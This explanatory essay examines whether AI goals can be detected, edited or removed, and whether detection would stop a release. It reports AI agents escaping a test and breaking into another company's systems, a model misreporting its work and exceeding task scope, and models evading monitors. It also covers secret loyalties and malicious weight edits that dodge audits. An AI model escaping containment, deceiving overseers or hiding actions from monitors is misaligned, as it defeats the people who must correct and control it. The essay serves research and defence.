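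The model also began to lose its other representations of the same topics. Probes without access to the flags identified the topics 71.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.3% for probes given all of the original model's activations. For finance, a topic without a flag, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Ye and Cui argue that a model with limited space gains nothing from keeping a second copy of information that is reliably available in one place. If that is right, training could concentrate a goal where developers can reach it, which would make removal and redirection easier too. But the other representations eroded only partly, and the evidence for control consists of sample stories, with no measured success rate. The 16 flags barely reduced the model's ability to predict text, while reserving 128 numbers reduced it noticeably more.

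A topic is also much easier to label than a goal. Ye and Cui generated 50,000 texts and knew which topics each one needed. To build a flag for honesty, they would need examples of the model being honest because it aims to be and examples of it being honest because somebody is watching, and both kinds may contain the same words. Their method also trained all 3.8 billion of the model's weights on about 100 million tokens, so it isn't editing alone.

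None of these experiments installed a general goal by editing alone. The edits to finished networks reused behaviors the networks had already learned, such as seeking cheese, declining to cheat or acting on a request. The methods that created something new used training, and they produced either a topic switch or a part of the network that the developers could delete.

The ordering mostly holds for edits to a finished network. Suppression with one direction was nearly complete, while redirection was partial and removal tends not to last. The ordering is a weaker guide to how removal compares with redirection, because the experiments used such different networks and measures. It fails when developers can prepare a place in the network in advance, since removal by routing then worked better than redirection did in the maze. It also ignores how many conditions the new behaviour depends on. Making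 a model stop asking questions is easier than making it ask only the right ones, although both are forms of suppression.

### What ordinary training achieves

Developers don't need any of these methods if ordinary training can fix the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measures what training can do. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed had about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents weren't allowed to use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.

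For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five tests, and this mean is zero if any test fails to improve. For all ten failures, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In two separate runs on sycophancy, however, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

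The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing results, and their score is the best of about 150 attempts. In a more realistic trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the released version's 72%, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

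The agents could have used interpretability, but they mostly trained models on their own better answers or on preferences between answers. The exception was jailbreaks, where they combined ordinary safety training with edits to the direction associated with refusal. For the other failures, they could improve a model's behaviour without knowing where in the network it came from, so they avoided the difficulties of editing.

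These results cover only behaviour on tests, so they don't show whether the models' goals changed. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so training hasn't been shown to produce more lasting changes than editing. The main limitation of training is that the agents need a score to improve, so they can't work on a rare or unfamiliar failure until somebody has found it and built a test for it.

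## Would a detected bad goal stop a release?

Detecting a bad goal reduces risk only if the developer acts on the finding. The developer can repair the model by editing it, retrain it, restrict what it can do, delay its release, or halt the work altogether.

### Five responses

| Response | What it involves | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Steering the model or editing its weights | What causes the behaviour, and that the edit changed it |
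| Retrain | Further training, or starting again | A failure that training can target, with another test kept out of training |
| Restrict | Fewer tools, tighter isolation, closer monitoring | A reasonable suspicion |
| Delay | Holding back the release to investigate | A problem serious enough for the company's leaders to accept the cost |
| Halt | Giving up the model, or stopping training on all similar ones | A danger that convinces people who will lose money or status by stopping |

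Restricting a model needs the weakest evidence because restrictions work the same way whatever the model's goal is. Halting needs the strongest evidence, and if rivals must stop too, that evidence also has to convince people outside the company.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a response affects the evidence it needs. Let p be the probability that the goal is real, H the harm that releasing the model would then cause, and C the cost of a response that prevents the harm. The response is worthwhile if

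p > C/H

Suppose the detected goal, if real, would cause $100 billion in harm. Extra monitoring at $50 million is worthwhile if the chance that the goal is real exceeds 0.05%. The threshold is 2% for a delay that costs $2 billion, and 20% for abandoning a $20 billion model.

Those thresholds count harm to everyone. A company that would bear only a fifth of the harm has a financial reason to delay only above a threshold of 10%. If it also expects rivals to cause half of the harm even if it delays, the threshold rises to 20%. Commercial pressure can therefore stop a company from delaying a release even when it fully believes the evidence.

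People can also draw different conclusions from the same alarm if they started with different suspicions. With the detector from the earlier filter arithmetic, which has a 5% false alarm rate, someone who thought a bad goal was 20% likely should raise that estimate to 82% after an alarm. Someone who started at 1% should only go up to 15%, and would not abandon the $20 billion model.

### Would a bad thought convince anyone?

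Amodei hoped that interpretability would settle such disagreements. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations, because researchers couldn't "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both groups. He thought the lack of definitive evidence made it hard to rally support for dealing with the risk, so a scan that exposed such thoughts would be politically as well as technically useful.

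Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in the same year that such a scan probably wouldn't persuade the people who mattered. He imagined a detector predicting that an action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, though humans couldn't see what was wrong with the action even after someone explained it. Greenblatt doubted that this would trigger a strong response, even if excellent theory and experiments supported the detector. The same would be true of a deception probe that became more active when researchers gave the model a fake opportunity to escape. He thought that evidence for drastic action would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people could understand.

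The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose researchers find the model secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, and suppose they would find this in half of models with a bad goal but in only 0.1% of harmless ones. The person who started at 1% should now raise their estimate to 83%. That person can also see what the model did, whereas an outsider has to trust the detector's 5% false alarm rate, which comes from earlier experiments, most likely on planted goals.

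But Greenblatt's argument is mostly a judgement about what people find convincing, and there are some historical counterexamples. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because of measurements that hardly any voter could check. Scientists had used those instruments for decades, though, and nobody has a comparable record with deception probes. Greenblatt also thinks internal evidence might be enough if researchers could read malign reasoning in a model and use it to closely predict what the model did next.

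### Turning a reading into a demonstration

Greenblatt mainly suggests using a model's internals to find behavioural evidence that would otherwise be hard to find. If a reading of the CoinRun agents' internals showed that they ignored the coin, a researcher would know to move the coin. People who know nothing about activations could then watch an agent run past it.

Researchers have used this method on an image classifier. They studied its internals and predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make it answer "shark", and it did. With a language model, a researcher might notice that a feature linked to concealment activates whenever the model handles access keys, then build realistic tasks that involve access keys and see whether the model steals any.

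The search for such an input should not be too aggressive. Greenblatt warns that with enough optimization, researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. Suppose a thorough search finds such an input for 95% of models with a bad goal and for 90% of harmless ones. Finding one would then raise the probability that a model has a bad goal from 1% to only about 1.1%. In a fairer demonstration, researchers would use ordinary-looking inputs, report how many they tried, and repeat the search on models they have good reason to trust.

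Internals can also help people interpret an action they have already seen. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that an agent might fail a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake or on purpose, and the record of its actions could look the same either way. A reading of its internals that favours one explanation is useful here, although Greenblatt expects such readings to play only a minor part in convincing outsiders.

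This approach stops working when a model's actions become too subtle or complex for people to understand. A misaligned model could then do harm without leaving evidence that humans would recognise, and people would have only internal readings to go on. Greenblatt notes that these readings might still convince other AI systems, if AI systems were making the important decisions by then.

### What happens after a model is caught

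Behavioural evidence may not be enough either. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, doubted that developers who caught an AI trying to escape would slow down or stop using it. The obvious policy is for developers to stop deploying a model once they have caught it trying to escape. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan". The post describes it as plausible that developers will adopt the plan, and acknowledges that this might seem an absurdly weak thing to ask of them.

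Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers what to do if developers knowingly deploy models that scheme against them. It suggests that a developer that kept using such a model without good reason might at least spend far more of its resources on reducing the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect developers to retrain the model until the warnings stop, which could leave the same goal in place.

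When Shlegeris and Amodei wrote, these were guesses about events that hadn't happened. In 2026, OpenAI had to make several such decisions.

### The training pauses

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI* that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running during those tests. OpenAI therefore couldn't have learned of the problem from readings of the model's internals, and the evidence came from the attack itself.

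OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI cited the attack and preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said capabilities had been advancing much faster, and EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that he asked the industry to coordinate on common safety standards.

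The second pause began in September. A model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (a Chinese news report).

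A model's action triggered this pause too. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors discovered the breach but doesn't specify whether a probe or a system reading the transcript detected it first. Either way, the engineers could confirm the breach from network traffic without any hypothesis about the model's goals.

Both pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of Shlegeris's doubts, since a leading developer did stop valuable work after its models misbehaved. But OpenAI mainly used the time to improve isolation, monitoring and security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted after finding and fixing flaws in its defences. These repairs make it harder for a model to escape, whatever its goals are, but they don't show that escaping is no longer one of those goals.

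### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the question here, because it concerned a release and the reason was alignment. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. According to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking with the user.

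News reports said that "internal tests" revealed these problems, meaning tests run inside the company, not tests of the model's internals. Every finding in Rai's account is about behaviour, as is every finding in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which adds that the model turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Neither mentions a probe or any other measurement of activations. OpenAI may also have used such measurements, but the published explanation doesn't depend on them.

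The evidence also doesn't show a bad goal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but worse at stopping where its permission ended. A model could behave this way because it values completing tasks above honesty, or because training taught it habits of persistence. The first explanation would be more worrying, and causal tests of the model's internals might help distinguish them. OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing which was right.

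OpenAI would need to know more to fix the problem. It planned to investigate the cause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company would keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. This plan combines delay with retraining, and OpenAI would need a held-out test to know whether the retraining had worked.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the last model released before the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI released it with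 stronger safeguards. Worse reporting had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not stop this one, so the decision seems to depend on how bad the problem is and what else protects users. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's checks would not be enough if it mattered most.

The commercial cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to judge. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start. But OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. OpenAI also had reasons to be cautious, because Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. A company with no recent model and no court case might have decided differently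 on the same evidence.

### Where OpenAI uses probes

OpenAI reads its models' internals as part of everyday monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system in which activation probes are "Layer 0". When a probe flags something, a language model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If that model also flags a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before a person is alerted.

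This is close to what Greenblatt recommended. The company uses the internal reading to decide where to look, and it bases any decision to intervene on evidence that people can inspect. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, which is reasonable when an alarm leads only to further review.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This sample can reveal misalignment that the probes often miss. If the reviewer found three bad cases in it, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60. But a single missed escape attempt would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

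According to NDTV Profit's October article *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer because the probes are so sensitive. In August, however, Help Net Security described classifiers that read activations and inspected every token the monitored models produced. OpenAI may have changed the system in between. If the October description also applied in September, a system reading the transcript caught the model that reached the internet.

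The August rules did contain one strong commitment. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Pausing when uncertain is practical here because a short pause to one run disrupts little. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

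These rules protect only against what the monitors can detect. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

### Promises made in advance

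Greenblatt describes one way internal evidence could affect a developer's actions even if it convinced few people. The developer could commit beforehand, perhaps in a legally binding contract, to a particular response if a specified detector gave a specified result. He compares this to a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. Nobody would then have to win an argument about how to respond after the detection, when stopping had become expensive.

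The detector would have to be very good for a company to sign. Suppose the contract requires a halt after any alarm, and the company tests ten versions of a model during training. With a 5% false alarm rate and independent errors, a perfectly good model would have a

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

chance of triggering a halt. A rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about 1%, but the company would need thousands of tests on harmless models to establish that the rate was so low.

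Existing commitments to stop a release mostly depend on a model's dangerous capabilities rather than its goals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions under which developers said they would halt development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. A model with a bad goal but modest abilities therefore wouldn't cross any of the main thresholds.

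Developers can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change was about competition, and neither internal nor behavioural evidence of a bad goal played an evident part in it. It also shows that a voluntary commitment is weak, since the company that made it can change it when rivals catch up.

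A law could bind every competitor, but it would have to specify what to measure. Amodei argued in 2025 that requiring interpretability tests by law would be premature because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act in mind, covers some risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. A model with a goal of evading oversight could therefore fall within the framework's scope before release, but that doesn't mean a probe reading would have to stop the release.

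### Making the developer prove its case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to give good reasons to think the model is safe. A lack of evidence then counts against release, even if no one has shown that the model has a bad goal. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, says that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

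*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes extending the idea to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a requirement for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training".

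Among the guidelines' many practical measures, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions cleaning up training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. None of these requires knowing the model's goal. Internal evidence could contribute most to a proposal to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so it could easily pass a threshold based only on what it writes.

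Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, explains why this matters for the whole argument. Developers usually infer that a model is aligned from its good behaviour in a finite set of tests, and they rarely examine that inference. Suppose a model with a bad goal recognises every test and behaves perfectly. It passes with the same probability as a good model, so

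(good : bad after the tests) = (good : bad before the tests) × 1

and a thousand more tests of the same kind would add nothing. An internal measurement could break the tie if it differed between the two models.

Redwood Research points out that unless an assessment reliably finds bad motives, a clean result leaves the developer relying on its prior belief that training usually works.

Anthropic came closest to using internals in this way when it cited the suppression of the model's awareness of being tested in its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, but that internal evidence supported a release. In the OpenAI decisions of 2026, the stated evidence for stopping was the models' behaviour.

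## Who else could use a reliable way to edit goals

A method that could reliably write "be honest with the user" into a model could also write "help whoever installed this goal". Attackers would want much the same qualities from the method as developers. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes an attacker who wants a false fact to spread through a model's reasoning without disturbing its answers to unrelated questions. Developers want the same from an edit that corrects a fact, and would want it even more from one that corrects a goal.

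Fine-tuning already makes many kinds of misuse possible. Goal editing would add to the danger if it were more precise, cheaper, or less likely to cause noticeable side effects.

### Secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one particular flaw into code whenever it sees a password. One with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help the principal in every conversation and choose its own methods.

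The closest public example was apparently an accident. In July 2025, people noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it.

A deliberate loyalty could be much more dangerous. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace these people, and that secret loyalties could let a small group control those systems. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers how to stop attackers from planting examples in a model's training data to create such loyalties.

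Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also see training data as the main route. They think states are the most likely attackers, but they pay particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They doubted that the models of the time could scheme for anyone without a trigger, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, so that limit may not last long.

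Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct changes to the weights because these are easy to spot. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the loss jump. But only crude changes are this easy to spot. A good goal edit would leave the model's performance on ordinary text almost unchanged, so neither sign would appear. It would also leave no poisoned training data to find.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that training data provided the best evidence of a hidden loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician in harmful ways under particular conditions. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to benefit. Auditors then used five methods of questioning, collecting 30 answers with each. When they didn't know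 which politician the models favoured, they detected nothing, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. A language model that rated the training conversations did pick out planted examples, although its precision fell when the researchers mixed in more ordinary conversations.

Auditors did better once they knew the politician's name. Between 5 and 9 of the 150 answers from each of the three models then revealed the loyalty. Even these few answers are useful, because an auditor needs only one clear giveaway, and the untrained models produced none once the researchers had checked the flagged answers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the existence of a principal a foothold for defenders. Unlike a goal that emerges by accident, a secret loyalty always favours somebody, so auditors can list the likely beneficiaries and test each one. The list has to include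 the right name, though, and even with the right name, auditors got at most one giveaway from each of three models trained on more diluted data.

Lamerton and Roger also found that the loyalty took much longer to train than a simple backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. An editing method would therefore save attackers the most effort on the more flexible loyalties, which are also more dangerous. No existing editing method seems able to instill them. Edits that researchers have computed for facts don't carry over well even to simple logical consequences of those facts, so for now an attacker would have to rely on training, as a developer would.

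### Altered copies of open models

If a model's weights are public, an attacker can alter it without access to the company that made it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, imagine somebody publishing a version of an open model that is better at summarising news but also contains edits favouring a political view. Sites that host models let people upload altered versions without checking how they were made. A journalist who used this version might pass its slant on to many readers who had never heard of the model.

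Editing a fact in a model already takes little data and time. ROME needs one example per fact, while Youssef and colleagues estimate that LoRA needs hundreds and full fine-tuning needs thousands. Another method requires training a helper network first, but can then change ten facts in a model with 7 billion parameters in less than seven seconds. The edited model runs as fast as before.

Youssef and colleagues consider several objections. Some edits have made models unusable, but later versions of the methods avoid most of these failures. Most people use commercial models that outsiders can't edit, but employees could, and some organisations prefer open models for privacy. Unedited models also contain biases and falsehoods, but an edited model may be harder to catch because it misbehaves only on a chosen subject.

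The last reply depends on precision that editors don't always achieve. Youssef and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding one gender-biased sentence to Llama 3 increased most other kinds of bias. An edit like that does more harm than the attacker planned, but it is also easier to notice. A reliable way to edit goals would give the attacker more control over how far the change spreads, and therefore over who notices it.

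People can already remove the safeguards from an open model by fine-tuning it. Goal editing could make this cheaper and less damaging to the model's abilities.

### Faster development of agents

Developers would have strong commercial reasons to use goal editing too. They now have to train an agent further to adapt it to a new kind of work and to stop it from cheating. If they could set its goal directly, they could adapt one agent to many tasks at little cost. They would also have fewer reasons to delay a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it tended to exceed the scope of its tasks, and a dependable edit might have let the company release it on time. That would be an improvement if the edit also worked outside tests, but otherwise it would be seriously dangerous.

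### Tracing and undoing an edit

Tools for detecting goals are less useful to an attacker, and they can help uncover what an attacker has done. Interpretability researchers could check whether a model gives one person or country a special role in its decisions that similar ones don't have. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person or country. Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that involve questioning a model from outside, so their results don't show whether searching its internals would have worked better.

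Researchers have made more progress on detecting edits to facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* studies a defender who has the edited weights but not the originals, and who doesn't know what the attacker changed. Using 600 edited matrices, the researchers trained the other weights in the edited layer so that the model would name the answer each edit had inserted. On new edits, the model named the inserted answer between 88.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model and editing method. Accuracy was still above 85% for kinds of fact that were not in the training data.

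To undo an edit, the researchers split the edited matrix W′ into rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the strength of a piece, and u and v are the column and row that make it up. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to dominate the first few pieces. The researchers deleted those pieces and kept the rest. The table shows the results of deleting the first 15 pieces after ROME edited 310 facts, one at a time.

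| Model | Model still gives the false answer | Model's original answer returns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-J | 2.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 62.6% |

The method worked best on the oldest model, where the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3 and Qwen, the edit was split across several pieces. A change to a goal might be spread even more widely, and nobody has shown that this method would find it.

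Defenders have an easier task if they kept a copy of the original weights. In the earlier example of ROME, the edit changed W from the identity matrix to one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting the old matrix from the new one leaves rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). This difference has rank one, which shows that the editor changed one fact, and its only non-zero column corresponds to the edited key, (1, 0). *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to count the edited facts and identify their subjects. The count would be unreliable if the attacker had also fine-tuned the model, as in the example of the news summariser, because the difference would contain both changes.

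These defences can also undo good edits. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single pattern of deletions that removes 10% of the weights in the edited layer. It reversed 83% of ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL and also worked on edits the researchers hadn't used to find it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the original fact through learned prompts, without changing the weights. If edits to goals also left the old goal in place, someone could use similar tools to restore a bad goal that the developer thought it had replaced.

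### How detection can mislead

A clean audit can make people trust a model that they should have kept examining. Lamerton and Roger's auditors would have passed every model if they had not known who the principal was. An attacker with access to the training process could also tamper with the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 planted examples were enough to give a safety classifier a hidden weakness.

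Auditors can also wrongly flag a harmless model. In one test, Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the principal and the conditions that activated the loyalty. The auditor drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest trained model, and in 70% of its audits of the same model before they trained it to be loyal. There were only 20 audits of each, so the difference may be partly chance, but the auditor couldn't tell the two apart. Auditors therefore need to compare a suspect model with a harmless one and test for loyalty to other principals.

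A government could use the same tools to screen models for opinions it disliked. Banerjee and Aarne want the United States government to test the models it buys for political bias, including bias in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. They also admit that such tests "can easily become politicized", because people disagree about what counts as neutral. Reading a model's internals would not settle that disagreement and might make matters worse, since an official could reject a model for representing an unwelcome view it never expressed. Testing whether a model secretly serves somebody is easier to defend, because the question is about deception and people with different politics can agree on the answer.

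### Should researchers publish?

In 2023, the argument over publishing interpretability research was mainly about capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn thought there was no general answer. They proposed weighing how much each result would help alignment against how much it would help people build more capable systems, and showing the riskier results to a small trusted group first. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supported the research but urged researchers to stop publishing openly if they came to understand AIs well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He accepted that secrecy would slow their work, and to limit the delay he suggested sharing results among people in different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

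The case for publishing is stronger for detection. Outsiders who don't trust a developer need to be able to check its model, and a secret detector can't reassure them. But an attacker can keep adjusting a model until it passes a published detector. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing their methods and error rates while keeping some probes and labelled examples private, as with a held-out test.

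Chan and Hobbhahn's caution seems right for a method that reliably sets goals, since a single release could help every kind of attacker. It's too late to apply that caution to editing facts, because free software already lets people with little programming experience do it. One of the researchers behind *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggested publishing the findings from studying models with planted loyalties, but not how to make them.

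Complete secrecy would create a different danger. If only one company knew how to set goals, its executives could use the method without outside auditors knowing what traces to look for. Soares's idea of a trusted network would work better if it included independent auditors, who could develop tests for the method before anyone published it.

### Controlling who can change a goal

Companies usually secure a model's weights to prevent theft. Banerjee and Aarne argue that protecting them from secret changes is a separate problem that has received too little attention. The simplest check uses a hash, a short code computed from the weights that will almost certainly change if even one weight does. A company could compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved copy, and would detect a tiny goal edit as easily as a completely different model. But the check can't show that the approved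 copy was sound. If somebody planted a loyalty during training, the approved copy would contain it too, and the hashes would still match.

Training is harder to protect because the weights are supposed to change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to record each change and the data behind it, but they expect this to take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. If developers could make training exactly repeatable, auditors could instead rerun selected parts and compare the results.

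Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each deployment, with a record of who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Developers could extend this rule to goal changes. In one respect, direct editing would be easier to govern than training, because an edit happens at a definite time and has a stated target that reviewers can question, while training can change a model's goals without anyone intending it. The rule would still depend on detection, because reviewers can't refuse a change they don't know about.

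For open models, Youssef and colleagues suggest checking that a published model resulted from the training its publisher describes. They also propose voluntary badges for publishers who declare their edits, which would reward honest publishers but wouldn't stop a dishonest one from making a false declaration. A more ambitious idea is to train models so that any edit ruins them unless the editor has a private key, but this would give whoever held the key even more power over the model.

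Requiring several people to approve a goal change, like using several detectors, adds little protection if they are likely to fail together. This would be likely if the approvers all answered to an executive who wanted the change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that access controls apply to executives too, and that governments buy models from several companies and get their auditing tools from a different supplier. At least one approver should work outside the company, so that its executives can't dismiss them for refusing.
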